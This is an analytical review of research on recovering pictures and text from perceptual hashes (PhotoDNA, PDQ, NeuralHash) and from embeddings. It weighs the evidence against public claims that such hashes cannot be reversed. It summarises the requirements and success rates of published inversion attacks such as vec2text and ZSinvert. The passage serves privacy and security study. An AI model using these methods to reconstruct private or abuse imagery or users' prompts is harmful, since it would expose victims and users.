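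Prokos and colleagues write that it is difficult for a hash to tolerate small changes and also have the security properties of a cryptographic hash. They add that the widely used perceptual hashes were not designed to resist attackers. Companies have instead relied on guarding the lists of hashes, and Microsoft and NCMEC have also tried to guard the PhotoDNA algorithm.

### What the length of a hash tells

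A hash of *k* bits can distinguish at most 2^*k* pictures. A colour picture of the size NeuralHash accepts takes up about 3.1 million bits before compression, and its hash takes up 96. Hashing therefore discards most of the detail, in the strict sense that many possible pictures share each hash and no method can tell from the hash alone which of them was the original.

This limit gives less protection than it seems to, because nearly all of those possible pictures are static. If people had taken ten trillion photographs, 44 bits would be enough to give each one a unique number. A 96-bit hash is therefore long enough, in principle, to identify any one of them, though it is far too short to contain the photograph itself.

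PhotoDNA's hash is also more than a fifth the size of the thumbnail it is computed from. The 26-by-26 thumbnail takes up 5,408 bits at one byte per pixel, and the hash takes up 1,152. Most of the loss of detail happens when the software shrinks the picture to that thumbnail, which can still show a good deal.

Length is nevertheless a poor measure of how well a hash tells pictures apart. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel hashed about 200,000 photographs of celebrities' faces and used the number of accidental matches to estimate how long an ideal hash with the same performance would be. The estimate was about 31 bits for NeuralHash, which produces 96-bit hashes. For PhotoDNA, which produces 1,152-bit hashes, it was about 34 bits at a threshold of 150, although this figure is based on a single accidental match.

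The bits carry so little information partly because faces look alike. In the NeuralHash test, 30 of the 96 bits had the same value in more than 65% of the faces. No bit was this lopsided for pictures without people. Steinebach found a similar unevenness in PhotoDNA when he hashed 160,000 varied photographs. The numbers in the hashes averaged about 64, half of what an even spread from 0 to 255 would give, and tended to be higher in the middle of the picture than at its borders.

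The length of a hash does not by itself determine how much of a picture's appearance someone can recover. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel warn that longer hashes give away more, which is right if the extra bits describe something new. But in *Perceptual Hash Inversion Attacks on Image-Based Sexual Abuse Removal Tools*, pictures rebuilt from the simple average hash were on average closer to the originals, by all three of the study's measures, than those rebuilt from PDQ. An average hash is usually a quarter as long as a PDQ hash, but each of its bits refers to a particular place in the picture, which probably makes the picture easier to rebuild.

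Such rebuilding is possible because real pictures follow regular patterns. A neural network trained on many photographs learns which arrangements of light and dark usually belong to a face, and what faces usually look like up close. Given a hash, it can produce a detailed picture that fits. Some of the detail comes from the hash and some from the training pictures, and Steinebach asks which contributes more.

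Colour shows how difficult it can be to separate what a hash reveals from what a network learned from its training pictures. Athalye's *Inverting PhotoDNA* reports that his network learned to add colour to the pictures it rebuilt, although PhotoDNA discards colour at the start. The network may well give grass the right colour, because grass is usually green. But two pictures that differ only in whether a coat is red or blue give the same hash if the red, green and blue values in each pixel add up to the same total. The rebuilt coat will then have whatever colour the training pictures made most likely.

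## Rebuilding pictures from perceptual hashes

Microsoft and NCMEC have both told the public that nobody can turn a perceptual hash back into a picture. In July 2024 Microsoft's website stated that a PhotoDNA hash "is not reversible, and therefore cannot be used to recreate an image". Another Microsoft page, *How we use Technology to detect harmful content*, made the same claim about both PhotoDNA and MD5. The claim is well founded for MD5, but a PhotoDNA hash has to keep some trace of what the picture looks like.

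NCMEC gives a similar assurance to users of its Take It Down service, who have more to lose. The service computes the hash on the user's own device, so the picture never leaves it. In July 2026 the service's website still said that images and videos "cannot be reverse engineered or created from the hash values" that NCMEC receives.

Whether these assurances are true depends on what counts as recreating a picture. The exact file cannot be recovered from the hash, but an approximation could still harm the person in the picture. Several research groups have tested how close an approximation they can get.

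### Learning which pictures go with which hashes

Most of these tests train a neural network on many ordinary photographs paired with their hashes, so that it learns which kinds of picture go with which hashes. The network is then given the hash of a picture it has never seen, and it generates a picture that could plausibly have that hash. The researchers need to be able to run the hash function, but they don't need to know how it works.

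The reconstruction also depends on the training pictures. The 4 by 4 average hash worked out earlier shows only a bright band above a dark mass. From that hash, a network trained on portraits would probably draw a person, while one trained on landscapes might draw an equally detailed hill. Both would put the light and dark areas in the right places, but the other details would be guesses.

A convincing picture is therefore weak evidence by itself. To judge one of these tests, a reader needs to know how often the details were right and how often they would have been right if the network had ignored the hash.

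### Thumbnails from PhotoDNA

Athalye tested Microsoft's assurance in 2021, after a copy of the PhotoDNA software leaked. His neural network turned the 144 numbers of a PhotoDNA hash into a picture of 100 by 100 pixels, which he described as a thumbnail-quality reproduction. He demonstrated it on a picture from *Sports Illustrated* and on one of a person who does not exist. In both cases, the network recovered a rough body shape and a face.

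He trained four versions of the network: one on celebrity portraits, one on everyday scenes, one on 100,000 images from Reddit and one on a mixture of all three. He then gave every version the same hashes to see how much the training pictures mattered. The version trained only on portraits reproduced faces best, but it also tended to put faces into pictures of other things. The Reddit version sometimes added traces of "image unavailable" notices, which were common in its training images and did not come from the hash.

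The version trained on everyday scenes gives better evidence of a leak. It could also reproduce a face, though less accurately than the portrait version. Its training pictures included faces but also many other things, so it most likely produced a face here because the hash contained information about one. The mixed version also reproduced several kinds of picture well.

Athalye reported no scores, and he chose most of his examples by hand, partly for the quality of the result. He also included five randomly selected everyday scenes to show how the network performs on average, and he acknowledged that the reconstructions are not always perfect. His work shows that a PhotoDNA hash can reveal a picture's rough content, but not how often this happens.

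### Telling what kind of picture it was

An attacker could also try to learn what a picture shows without rebuilding it. Nadeem, Franqueira and Zhai worked with Microsoft to test whether a computer could classify pictures from their PhotoDNA hashes (*Privacy verification of PhotoDNA based on machine learning*, 2019). Athalye quotes their conclusion that PhotoDNA is "resistant to machine-learning-based classification attacks".

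Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues got a different result for Apple's NeuralHash in 2021, when they used its hashes to predict what class of object each picture showed. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel report that the predictions were right up to 52% of the time in some categories. This is a substantial leak for those categories, because a blind guess among many classes would seldom be right. The predictions were less accurate for other categories.

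The two findings concern different hashes, so both could be correct. NeuralHash comes from a neural network trained on photographs, and its bits probably reflect the subject of a picture more closely than PhotoDNA's edge-based hash does. For example, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel found that certain NeuralHash bits are lopsided for faces but not for pictures without people.

Nadeem and colleagues' results are harder to reconcile with Athalye's, since both studied PhotoDNA. Anyone who can rebuild a picture well enough to see a person in it can also tell that the picture shows a person. The methods that Nadeem and colleagues tried failed, but others could work, and Athalye's examples suggest that an attacker can often recover at least the broad subject of a picture.

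When a list holds only abuse images, their broad subject is already known. Leaking the subject would matter more on a mixed list, where it could reveal what kind of banned material a particular company had found.

### Four hashes and a thousand celebrities

Sophie Hawkes and three colleagues tested whether an attacker with little money could rebuild faces from perceptual hashes. Their paper, *Perceptual Hash Inversion Attacks on Image-Based Sexual Abuse Removal Tools*, extends a method that Nick Locascio tried on the average hash in 2018. They applied it to the average hash, PhotoDNA, PDQ and NeuralHash, and were the first to publish reconstructions from the last two. They included PDQ because Take It Down uses it.

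Hawkes and colleagues trained their networks on only 1,000 celebrity portraits, which took about 86 hours on a graphics card released in 2015. They describe the results as striking. In the rebuilt pictures, they could make out the original person's hair colour, hair length, face shape and other facial features, as well as some of the background.

The pictures rebuilt from PhotoDNA were judged the best. Those from the average hash had sharp outlines but looked flat. Faces rebuilt from PDQ were smoother and more realistic but tended to be further from the original. Much of that realism probably came from the training portraits.

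For a more objective measure, the researchers also hashed each original and its rebuilt version and calculated the percentage of bits that matched. They did this with three hash functions, and the averages varied widely.

| Hash the picture was rebuilt from | Agreement by average hash | Agreement by PDQ | Agreement by NeuralHash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average hash | 96.4% | 57.7% | 68.1% |
| PDQ | 65.6% | 54.8% | 59.9% |
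| NeuralHash | 71.4% | 53.2% | 72.6% |
| PhotoDNA | 87.0% | 61.3% | 73.9% |

Hawkes and colleagues write that even a score of about 50% means they correctly rebuilt half of the image's features. This is a mistake, because they could expect roughly the same score from an unrelated picture.

The PDQ result looks weak, because 54.8% agreement is about 140 of the 256 bits, only 12 more than expected by chance. A platform using PDQ with the recommended threshold would treat two pictures as the same only if at least 226 bits agreed. The best picture rebuilt from a PDQ hash reached 178, so none would have matched its original.

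Even the 12 extra bits may not have come from the hash. Portraits resemble each other, with a face in the middle and hair around it, so the hashes of two different faces probably agree in somewhat more than half their bits. The 30 lopsided bits in NeuralHash illustrate this. If a network ignored the hash and always drew one typical face, whose hash had the most common value for every bit, that hash would still match those of other faces in at least about 55% of the bits.

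NeuralHash's score of 72.6% is well above this level, while PDQ's 59.9% is only a little above it. Hawkes and colleagues don't report how the rebuilt faces score against photographs of the wrong people, which would have checked the effect directly. They point to their best cases, such as a face rebuilt from PDQ whose average hash agreed with the original's in 62 of 64 bits, but a few close agreements would be likely anyway in a large collection of similar portraits.

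The 96.4% score for the average hash is partly circular, because the network received the same bits it was scored on and only had to reproduce the pattern of bright and dark squares. The PhotoDNA score is more informative. PhotoDNA records edges, so the network had to infer the layout of light and dark from them, yet the rebuilt pictures still matched the originals in 87% of the average hash's bits, or about 56 of 64. The similarity between portraits can't explain this score, since the PDQ network trained on the same kind of portraits and reached only 65.6%.

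The visible likeness is also better evidence than the PDQ scores. Hair length and background vary from one celebrity to another, and a network that did not use the hash could not consistently get them right. Hair colour is more doubtful, because PhotoDNA and PDQ can capture at most whether hair is light or dark. The researchers judged all these likenesses by eye and tested only faces. They cite other work to argue that image generators handle whole bodies equally well, but leave that test for later.

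The low PDQ scores don't prove PDQ is safe. If a rebuilt picture's hash is far from the hash it was made from, the network has left much of the information in that hash unused. Hawkes and colleagues expect that more computing power and training pictures would bring the rebuilt pictures closer to the originals.

Newer image generators would draw more lifelike faces, but not necessarily the right ones. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel found photographs of different people with identical NeuralHashes. No generator could determine from such a hash alone which person was in the original photograph.

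### Why another team called the hashes robust

Madden, Bhavsar and colleagues (2024) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks*. They tried to rebuild handwritten digits, celebrity portraits and varied photographs from the three hashes that companies have developed to detect abuse images. Their main results use a structural similarity score, which compares the patterns of light and dark in two pictures and is 1 for identical pictures.

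| Hash | Digits | Faces | Varied photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhotoDNA | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| PDQ | not reported | 0.44 | 0.26 |
| NeuralHash | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.14 |

Madden and colleagues reconstructed digits and faces with some success, but only from PhotoDNA. They attribute this to the regularity of these pictures. A network trained only on portraits produces a typical portrait, which looks right even if the hash contributed little. They got no meaningful reconstructions of the varied photographs, which they had to convert to black and white. They conclude that the hashes protect privacy well enough in practice.

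They also say that Athalye was wrong to claim success, because he used only celebrity portraits and overlooked that nobody could tell the rebuilt faces apart. The first criticism is incorrect, since he also used everyday scenes and images from Reddit. The second is fairer, although Athalye claimed only thumbnail-quality reproductions and did not say that anyone could identify a person from them.

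Most of the disagreement comes from how each team defines success. Madden and colleagues count an attack on a portrait as successful if someone can recognise the original face, while Hawkes and colleagues count visible features such as hair and face shape. If a network's reconstruction correctly showed long hair, a round face and a dark wall behind the person, Hawkes's team would call it a leak, but Madden's team would call it a failure unless the face was recognisable.

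Neither team reports measuring whether the faces could be recognised, for example by asking viewers to pick the original out of several photographs or by running face-recognition software on the rebuilt pictures. The claims that the faces are unrecognisable and that they show many identifiable features are therefore both judgements by eye.

The two teams' measurements agree more than their conclusions do. Of the three hashes both teams tested, PhotoDNA leaked the most information on every measure in their tables. The teams differ on whether PDQ or NeuralHash ranks second, and Hawkes's ranking of those two changes with the hash used for scoring.

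For varied photographs, Madden and colleagues' results seem to contradict those of Athalye, who recovered recognisable everyday scenes from PhotoDNA hashes. His choice of examples may explain part of the difference. But on another of Madden's measures, the average error per pixel, PhotoDNA reconstructions of varied photographs scored almost the same (0.14) as those of faces (0.13). The network may have reproduced the rough layout of light and dark in pictures that the researchers found meaningless.

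For PDQ and NeuralHash, the pixel error was higher, at 0.23 or 0.24 for both types of picture. The networks may have learned little from the hash and drawn something like an average picture. It is hard to be sure, because Madden and colleagues don't give the error an average picture would get.

The more useful definition of success depends on the harm. If the fear is that a stranger could identify the victim, recognition is the right test, and no published result passes it convincingly. But a rebuilt picture of an abuse scene could be harmful even if the face were blurred, because it might still show the position and outline of a body. And someone who already suspects whom the picture shows may need much less detail than a stranger to recognize the victim.

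Madden and colleagues also propose flipping some of the hash's bits at random as a defence. In their example of a face rebuilt from PhotoDNA, flipping a tenth of the bits made the result look quite different from the original. The results for varied photographs were less encouraging, as flipping a tenth of the bits left PhotoDNA's average similarity score at 0.41. The score fell to 0.21 only when they flipped three tenths.

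Flipping bits also makes matching less reliable. Flipping a tenth of a PDQ hash would change about 26 bits, close to the recommended match threshold of 30. An identical copy would usually still match, but a copy with modest edits often would not.

### Working backwards from PhotoDNA's formula

In March 2026, instead of treating PhotoDNA as a black box, Deryck and colleagues published the first mathematical description of a function that gave the same hashes as PhotoDNA for a large collection of test images. They call it "Alleged PhotoDNA" because Microsoft has never released the real formula.

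The description shows that PhotoDNA is piecewise linear, meaning that within certain ranges, doubling a small change in pixel brightness doubles its effect on each number in the hash. This is simple enough that the researchers could use standard mathematical methods to search for a picture that fits a given hash. They recovered the rough shapes in a picture, and they write that this disproves the claim that PhotoDNA is irreversible.

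Their result helps show how much of a rebuilt picture comes from training. These methods look for brightness values that fit the hash and don't depend on a network that has learned what faces look like, so the shapes should come almost entirely from the hash. This makes the result the clearest evidence so far that a PhotoDNA hash contains visible content, even though rough shapes are less impressive than a face with hair and a background.

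Deryck and colleagues report that their attacks take seconds or minutes on a personal laptop and succeed at or near 100% of the time. These figures cover a group of attacks, most of which forge matches or avoid detection rather than rebuild pictures. It is clear whether a forged match has worked, but nobody has defined how rough a shape can be and still count as recovered. The figures therefore don't show that an attacker could recognise the content of almost every picture on a list.

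### Recovering the training pictures instead

Some research on "deep hashing", which uses neural networks to compute hashes, targets the network's training data rather than the picture behind a given hash. In *Model Inversion Attack Against Deep Hashing* (2025), Zhao, Xu and colleagues tried to learn about the private pictures a company had used to train its hashing network. Their hypothetical attacker can submit pictures to the network and see the resulting hashes, but has no hash of any private picture.

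The attack works because these networks give pictures of the same class, such as photographs of one person, similar hashes. The attacker uses how the hashes of public pictures cluster to estimate where the hashes of the private classes would cluster. An image generator then produces pictures whose hashes fall near those estimated clusters. These pictures are typical of the private collection, such as a face resembling those in it.

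Zhao and colleagues therefore attack the trained model rather than recover a picture from a particular hash on a list, so their results provide little evidence about what a stolen list would reveal. The results would matter if someone trained a hash function on confidential or banned pictures and then let many companies use it. Each company could submit pictures and see their hashes, which is the access the attack requires.

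### Replies from NCMEC and Microsoft

Hawkes and colleagues wrote to NCMEC twice between August and December 2023. They explained that their results contradicted the service's public answer about hashes, and they offered details of a cryptographic alternative. They had received no reply when they published, and the website's answer was still the same in July 2026. The researchers kept their code and trained networks private and said they would share them only with organisations they had vetted.

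Microsoft has responded to the more recent work, at least in private. CyberInsider, a technology news site, reported in March 2026 that Microsoft had confirmed that some of the attacks by Deryck and colleagues affect the version of PhotoDNA now in use. The researchers withheld the details for safety reasons, and CyberInsider did not specify whether the confirmed attacks included recovering shapes. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel describe constructive discussions with Microsoft about their separate study of accidental matches. Apple reproduced all their NeuralHash results and told them it was looking for solutions. None of these replies directly addresses the assurance that nobody can recreate a picture from its hash.

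The PhotoDNA research also features in the political debate over European proposals to scan private messages. By 1 December 2026, 594 scientists had signed an open letter against the proposals, *Concerns of scientists and researchers Regarding the Proposed Detection Measures* (2026). They write that all widely used perceptual hashes are considerably less precise and secure than their makers first claimed. The letter adds little independent evidence about reconstruction, because it is mostly about false accusations and evasion, and Preneel is one of its press contacts.

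The evidence that hashes can leak pictures is weaker for Take It Down than for PhotoDNA. Athalye and Deryck's team both studied PhotoDNA, and the two teams that tested PDQ got poorer results from it. Nobody has published a convincing case of recovering a recognisable person from a PDQ hash. But NCMEC goes too far when it tells users that recreating a picture is impossible, because Hawkes and colleagues obtained likenesses with old equipment. The service could more accurately say that a hash may reveal a rough likeness to someone who steals or misuses it.

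Hawkes and colleagues advise people to submit a picture only if they are sure it is already online or have serious reason to believe it soon will be. Otherwise, they argue, submitting the hash might do more harm than good. Someone facing blackmail has a strong reason to submit, because the threat is immediate and the hash could stop copies from spreading on participating platforms. An attacker would first have to get hold of the hash, and would then probably obtain a blurred picture with no name attached, since the service doesn't ask for personal information. The choice is harder for someone worried about a picture that nobody else has.

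## Recovering content from embeddings

Embeddings are appealing for blocklists of AI prompts and outputs because they can match texts that mean the same thing in different words. The questions "How do I get a stain out of wool?" and "What removes marks from a woollen jumper?" share almost no words, yet a good encoder gives them similar numbers.

Software usually compares two embeddings by their cosine similarity, which measures how nearly they point in the same direction. It multiplies each number in one embedding by the matching number in the other, adds up the results, and divides the total by the product of the embeddings' lengths. Real embeddings usually contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but the toy embeddings (3, 4) and (4, 3) show the calculation. The total is 24 and each embedding has a length of 5, so the similarity is 24 ÷ 25, or 0.96. Identical embeddings score 1, and embeddings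 at right angles, such as (3, 4) and (4, −3), score 0.

A blocklist of embeddings would flag any text whose similarity to an entry reached a set minimum. One entry could then cover many wordings of a banned prompt, although lowering that minimum would also catch more harmless texts on the same subject. Stable Diffusion's safety filter used embeddings this way to recognise its hidden concepts in newly generated pictures.

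But as with perceptual hashes, an attacker can also use the score to judge how close a guess is, then change a few words and see whether the score rises.

### Guessing, comparing and correcting

Early attempts to recover text from embeddings produced little more than an unordered set of words. Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023) did far better with a method called vec2text, described in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*. They measured texts in tokens, the words and parts of words that language models work with. A token is roughly three-quarters of an English word, so 32 tokens are about 24 words.

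Vec2text uses two neural networks. The first, trained on millions of passages and their embeddings, guesses the text from the target embedding alone. The software then embeds the guess with the encoder that produced the target. The second network rewrites the guess based on the guess itself, both embeddings and the difference between them. The software repeats the embedding and rewriting for a set number of rounds, or stops earlier if the guess no longer improves.

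Morris and colleagues show this with a sentence about Nabo Gass, a German painter and glass artist born on 25 August 1954 in Ebingen. The first guess had the right name and country, but it had only "artist" as his profession and 11 August 1974 in Erlangen as his birth date and place. Its similarity to the target was 0.85. The second guess had the right profession and year but the wrong day and town, and scored 0.99. The third was missing only a comma, and the fourth matched the original exactly.

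Vec2text recovered 92% of 32-token Wikipedia passages exactly when it ran 50 rounds of correction and tried several alternative corrections in each round. When it followed only one correction at a time, it recovered 52% after 50 rounds. A version that could not see the embeddings of its own guesses recovered 4.2%, so most of the method's accuracy depended on this feedback from the encoder.

The researchers also tested Vec2text on hospital notes containing invented patient names. It recovered the full name in 89% of cases, though it reproduced only 26% of the notes exactly.

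An attacker who can use the encoder can also check his guesses by embedding them and comparing the results with the target embedding. Morris and colleagues found no sign that different texts sharing an embedding caused problems, so a guess that matches the target embedding exactly is almost certainly the original text. Even a low success rate is therefore useful to him, because he knows which reconstructions to trust.

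In *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings*, Seputis et al. (2025) reran the published networks and reproduced the main result, recovering 94% of the 32-token passages. Their scores on several other kinds of text were well below the original ones. They suspect that the original team used different versions of the networks and, for some datasets, smaller samples.

### What the attacker needs

To use Vec2text, an attacker has to run about five million passages through the target encoder, spend days training the networks, and repeat both steps for each new encoder. Later methods need less preparation, but most of them also recover less of the text.

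ALGEN, an attack that Chen, Xu and Bjerva published in 2025, needs only about 1,000 texts with their embeddings from the target encoder. The attacker trains a text generator on embeddings from their own encoder, then uses the 1,000 pairs to learn how to convert the target's embeddings into that encoder's format.

ZSinvert, introduced in *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2025), needs no pairs of texts and embeddings from the target encoder. An ordinary language model generates a text piece by piece, and the method keeps the versions whose embeddings are closest to the target. Another network then combines several attempts into one. The researchers trained this network on attempts against a single encoder, but it also worked for three others. Recovering a passage took about 90 seconds on one graphics card. The recovered text scored between 50 and 60 out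 of 100 for word overlap with the original.

Zhang and colleagues also tested reconstruction on the first 32 tokens of emails from the energy company Enron. They asked GPT-4 whether each reconstruction leaked any information about the original, and it answered yes for 82% to 92% of the emails, depending on the encoder. This is a lenient test, and the researchers don't report how often GPT-4 would answer yes if the reconstruction came from a different email. Their examples do show real leaks, though. One email was about printing something for St. Lucie County and a picture that was making money, and the garbled reconstruction included the place name, the printing and the picture.

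*Zero2Text* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2026) also works without any pairs collected in advance. It sent an average of 2,180 trial texts to the target encoder for each embedding it attacked, and used the replies to learn, during the attack, how that encoder's embeddings related to those of the attacker's own encoder. Against one of OpenAI's encoders, Zero2Text scored 26 out of 100 on a measure of how many words in the recovered text appear in the same order as in the original, while ALGEN scored 15. From a passage about BACnet, a communication protocol for building automation, Zero2Text recovered the protocol's name and purpose but not the passage's wording.

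Kim and colleagues report that vec2text did even worse than ALGEN on this measure, but they trained vec2text on 1,000 pairs instead of the usual millions. Their comparison is relevant to an attacker who can't collect more pairs, and it provides little evidence of how a fully trained vec2text would perform.

*Embedding Inversion via Conditional Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Xiao, 2026) removes a different requirement, access to the encoder after training. The method starts with a row of blanks and fills in all the positions over a few passes, guided by the embedding. Training still requires two million texts and their embeddings. The method got 81.3% of tokens correct on the training texts, and Xiao warns in the revised paper against reading this as a test result. The best rate of exact recovery was 13.1%. Xiao attributes the gap to the lack of feedback from the encoder, which fits what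 Morris and colleagues saw when they removed the feedback from vec2text.

*Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the attacker the least to work with. The attacker has stolen a large set of embeddings, but doesn't know which encoder produced them and can't query it. The method, vec2vec, relies on different encoders arranging meanings in similar patterns. It compares the overall shape of the stolen collection with that of embeddings from a known encoder, and learns to translate one into the other without any text embedded by both encoders. The researchers then used ZSinvert to reconstruct text from the translated embeddings. For the best pair of encoders, GPT-4o judged that the reconstructions revealed some information about the original email in 80% of cases, although the researchers tested only 50 emails.

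Vec2vec needs many embeddings to learn the translation. Jha and colleagues tested how often a translated embedding was closest to the correct one among 8,192 candidates. The rate was 81% with 50,000 embeddings from the unknown encoder and 1% with 10,000. A short list would therefore be fairly safe from this attack as long as the encoder stayed secret.

Keeping the encoder secret may be difficult. Raelijohn, Gambs and Rajotte (2026), in *Embedding Inference Attack*, identified the encoder behind a document search system without seeing any embeddings. They put the same question to the system and to 13 candidate encoders, and ruled out every candidate that returned different documents. A few questions were usually enough. The method assumes that the documents are public and that the right encoder is among the candidates, so the result doesn't carry over directly to a blocklist that has secret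 entries and answers only "match" or "no match".

| Method | Source | Text–embedding pairs needed from the target encoder | Queries to the encoder during the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| vec2text | Morris and colleagues | about 5 million | yes |
| ALGEN | Chen and colleagues | about 1,000 | no |
| ZSinvert | Zhang and colleagues | none | yes |
| vec2vec | Jha and colleagues | none, but tens of thousands of embeddings | no |
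| Zero2Text | Kim and colleagues | none | yes, about 2,180 per text |
| Masked diffusion | Xiao | 2 million | no |

These savings matter mainly for outsiders. A company that checks its own content against a shared list of embeddings must have the encoder, or at least unlimited use of it. A dishonest employee there could produce millions of pairs and run any number of queries. If the encoder ran on the company's own machines, nobody outside the company would see those queries. The employee could use vec2text, which is the most demanding method in the table but has the best record of exact recovery.

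### The latest figures for commercial encoders

The most recent measurements come from Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* They trained vec2text on two commercial encoders, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small and Mistral's mistral-embed, and on GTR-base, an older public encoder that Morris and colleagues had also attacked. They tested it on 800 texts in each of five categories. Every text was 60 to 80 characters long, or roughly a dozen words.

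The table shows the percentage of texts that vec2text recovered exactly, ignoring capital letters and stray spaces.

| Type of text | OpenAI | Mistral | GTR-base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health-related instructions | 47.4 | 31.6 | 14.8 |
| General instructions | 24.5 | 18.5 | 11.1 |
| Paraphrased instructions | 19.8 | 12.6 | 8.1 |
| Wikipedia passages | 14.4 | 9.9 | 9.0 |
| Short pieces of code | 9.8 | 7.0 | 6.0 |

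The instructions are requests like those people type into a chatbot, so they resemble the shorter prompts that AI companies might want to put on a shared list. The health-related ones are not medical records. Elaasar and Lopes suggest that the health-related instructions may have been easier to recover because many follow a pattern such as "What are the symptoms of...", but they did not test this explanation.

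Code was the hardest content to recover with all three encoders. A single wrong bracket or variable name prevents an exact match, and the networks had learned from ordinary web passages. Training them on code might improve recovery.

With 800 texts per category, the 47.4% figure has a sampling margin of error of about 3.5 percentage points either way. The gap between OpenAI and Mistral on health-related instructions is much larger. But the researchers trained the attack only once for each encoder, and another run might have given different results, so the figures don't show that Mistral's embeddings are inherently safer.

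Recovery from GTR-base embeddings depends heavily on the attack. Morris and colleagues recovered 92% of Wikipedia passages from this encoder, while Elaasar and Lopes recovered 9%. Morris and colleagues had trained their networks on Wikipedia passages of the same length as the test passages, and they used up to 50 rounds of correction with several alternatives in each. Elaasar and Lopes trained on general web passages of up to 128 tokens and used at most five rounds with one alternative. Their percentages reflect a fairly modest version of the attack, and a more thorough search could well recover more.

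Elaasar and Lopes did not run the attack without the embedding to measure how much text the networks could reproduce from general patterns of English alone. This omission hardly matters for exact recovery, because a network without the embedding would almost never produce the right dozen words in the right order. It matters more for their measure of similar meaning, on which every category of prose scored above 87 out of 100, because that measure tends to give fairly high scores even to unrelated English sentences.

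The attack on OpenAI's encoder took about 62 hours of training on five graphics cards. This is a serious expense for a hobbyist but a minor one for a company or a criminal group. An attacker can reuse the trained networks on any number of embeddings from that encoder.

### What happens with longer texts

A banned chatbot answer may be several pages long, but there is much less evidence on long texts than on short ones. Morris and colleagues attacked an earlier OpenAI encoder and exactly recovered 60.9% of texts of about 32 tokens, but only 8.0% of texts of about 81 tokens.

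Some of this drop is expected because a longer text has more places for an error. If every token has the same chance of being right, a 60.9% success rate on 32-token texts means each token is right about 98.5% of the time. At that accuracy, about 28% of the 81-token texts should have been recovered perfectly. Only 8.0% were, which implies an accuracy of about 97% per token, so individual tokens also became harder to recover.

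At 97% accuracy, most of a reconstructed text would still be readable. At 81 tokens, the word overlap between the reconstructions and the originals was 84 out of 100. For news articles of 128 tokens, the overlap was 51.5, and Seputis and Langerak got only 36.4 when they repeated that test.

The attack also works best on texts like those it was trained on. When Seputis and Langerak used networks trained on passages of up to 128 tokens to attack passages cut off at 32, they recovered only 4.8% exactly. The original team had used separate networks for that length and has not released them. Yet the same 128-token networks did very well on questions from Quora, which averaged 16 tokens. This may be because the questions are complete, while the shortened passages usually stop mid-sentence. Entries on a blocklist would more often be complete texts.

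ZSinvert recovers less of the wording to begin with, but it is less sensitive to text length. Zhang and colleagues tested it on texts of 16, 32, 64 and 128 tokens, and the word overlap stayed between 48 and 53.

None of these studies covers text longer than 128 tokens (about 100 words), although common encoders accept thousands of tokens. If the trend continues, a single embedding of a ten-page document would reveal its subject and perhaps some of its key terms, but not its text.

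A single embedding of a long document might miss a repost of one paragraph, because the paragraph's embedding could be too far from the document's to match. The list's designer could catch such reposts by splitting the document into short passages and listing an embedding for each, but each embedding would then be about as easy to invert as that of any other short text. An attacker who recovered enough passages could piece much of the document back together.

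### The gist and the working details

Recovering even the gist of a user's private prompt may be harmful, especially if it includes a name, but most of the danger in weapon instructions is in the details. A would-be attacker who learns that a list contains a text about making a certain weapon gains very little, because he still doesn't know the materials, the quantities or the order of the steps.

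Embeddings record such details more faintly than they record the subject. The second guess about Nabo Gass had the wrong birthday and the wrong town, yet its similarity to the target was already 0.99. In one of the hospital notes, vec2text changed the surname Arntson to Arpson but got most of the medical situation right. Across the notes, it did best on common words such as "arrived" and "transferred", and worst on specialised terms such as "hypoxic" and entries such as the time a patient's ventilation stopped.

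Faint details can still be recovered. Vec2text eventually found the correct date and town in the Gass sentence. ZSinvert, the less precise method, kept both numbers from a passage about paying around $450 to remove a 45-foot tree, though it rearranged the wording.

Seputis and Langerak tested the recovery of exact detail more directly by trying to reconstruct leaked passwords from their embeddings. Passwords have little meaning for an encoder to summarise, and one wrong character makes them useless. Vec2text recovered 36% of the easy ones, such as "sandy13", 22% of the medium ones and 4% of the hard ones. The hard passwords were also about three times as long as the easy ones, so length may account for some of the difference. The attack on another encoder recovered none, possibly because its networks had been trained on fewer texts.

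An attacker may be able to recover every detail of a short text and confirm the result by checking that its embedding is identical to the original's. With a long text, the attacker would probably get a readable approximation but couldn't easily tell which numbers were wrong, because a version with a wrong quantity can match the embedding almost as closely as the correct one. A language model can make the approximation fluent, but that doesn't show that it is accurate. Some details would be whatever the training data made most likely, like the colours in pictures rebuilt from PhotoDNA.

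This makes long technical instructions harder to recover in usable form than short prompts, at least with the methods published so far. But the evidence is indirect, because Elaasar and Lopes did not separately measure how often names and numbers survived, and none of the studies tried to recover a long set of instructions and checked whether it would still work.

### Embeddings of pictures and faces

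There is less evidence about pictures, and some of it concerns the text that goes with them. Image generators turn a user's prompt into an embedding before they draw anything. *EDITOR*, a 2025 paper on recovering the prompt behind a generated picture, includes a network that turns such embeddings back into words. On 2,500 picture captions, the paper reports a score of 0.97 out of 1 for similarity of meaning. Like the measure Elaasar and Lopes used, this score doesn't show how many captions were recovered word for word. But captions are short, and the results for other short texts suggest that many could be.

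Face embeddings are a special case because the encoder learns to keep the features that identify a person and discard much of the lighting and background. It does this because a face-recognition system has to produce similar embeddings for photographs of the same person taken years apart or in different light. A perceptual hash instead keeps the layout of light and dark, whoever is in the picture.

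In *Realistic Face Reconstruction from Facial Embeddings via Diffusion Models*, Han, Denzler and Li (2026) rebuild realistic, high-resolution faces from face embeddings by converting each embedding into a form that an existing image generator can use to draw the person. Their attack targets both ordinary face-recognition systems and systems designed to protect privacy. Unlike perceptual hashes, face embeddings hold exactly the information needed to identify a person, which makes them a poor choice for a list of abuse victims.

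For general pictures, an encoder like CLIP would be a natural choice, since it gives a photograph and a matching caption similar embeddings. Jha and colleagues tried to translate embeddings between CLIP and five text encoders. When they translated out of CLIP, the correct match ranked first 72% of the time with the best text encoder and almost never with the two worst. But they embedded only texts in these tests, so the results don't show how much of a photograph someone could recover from its CLIP embedding.

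### Why short texts are more exposed than pictures

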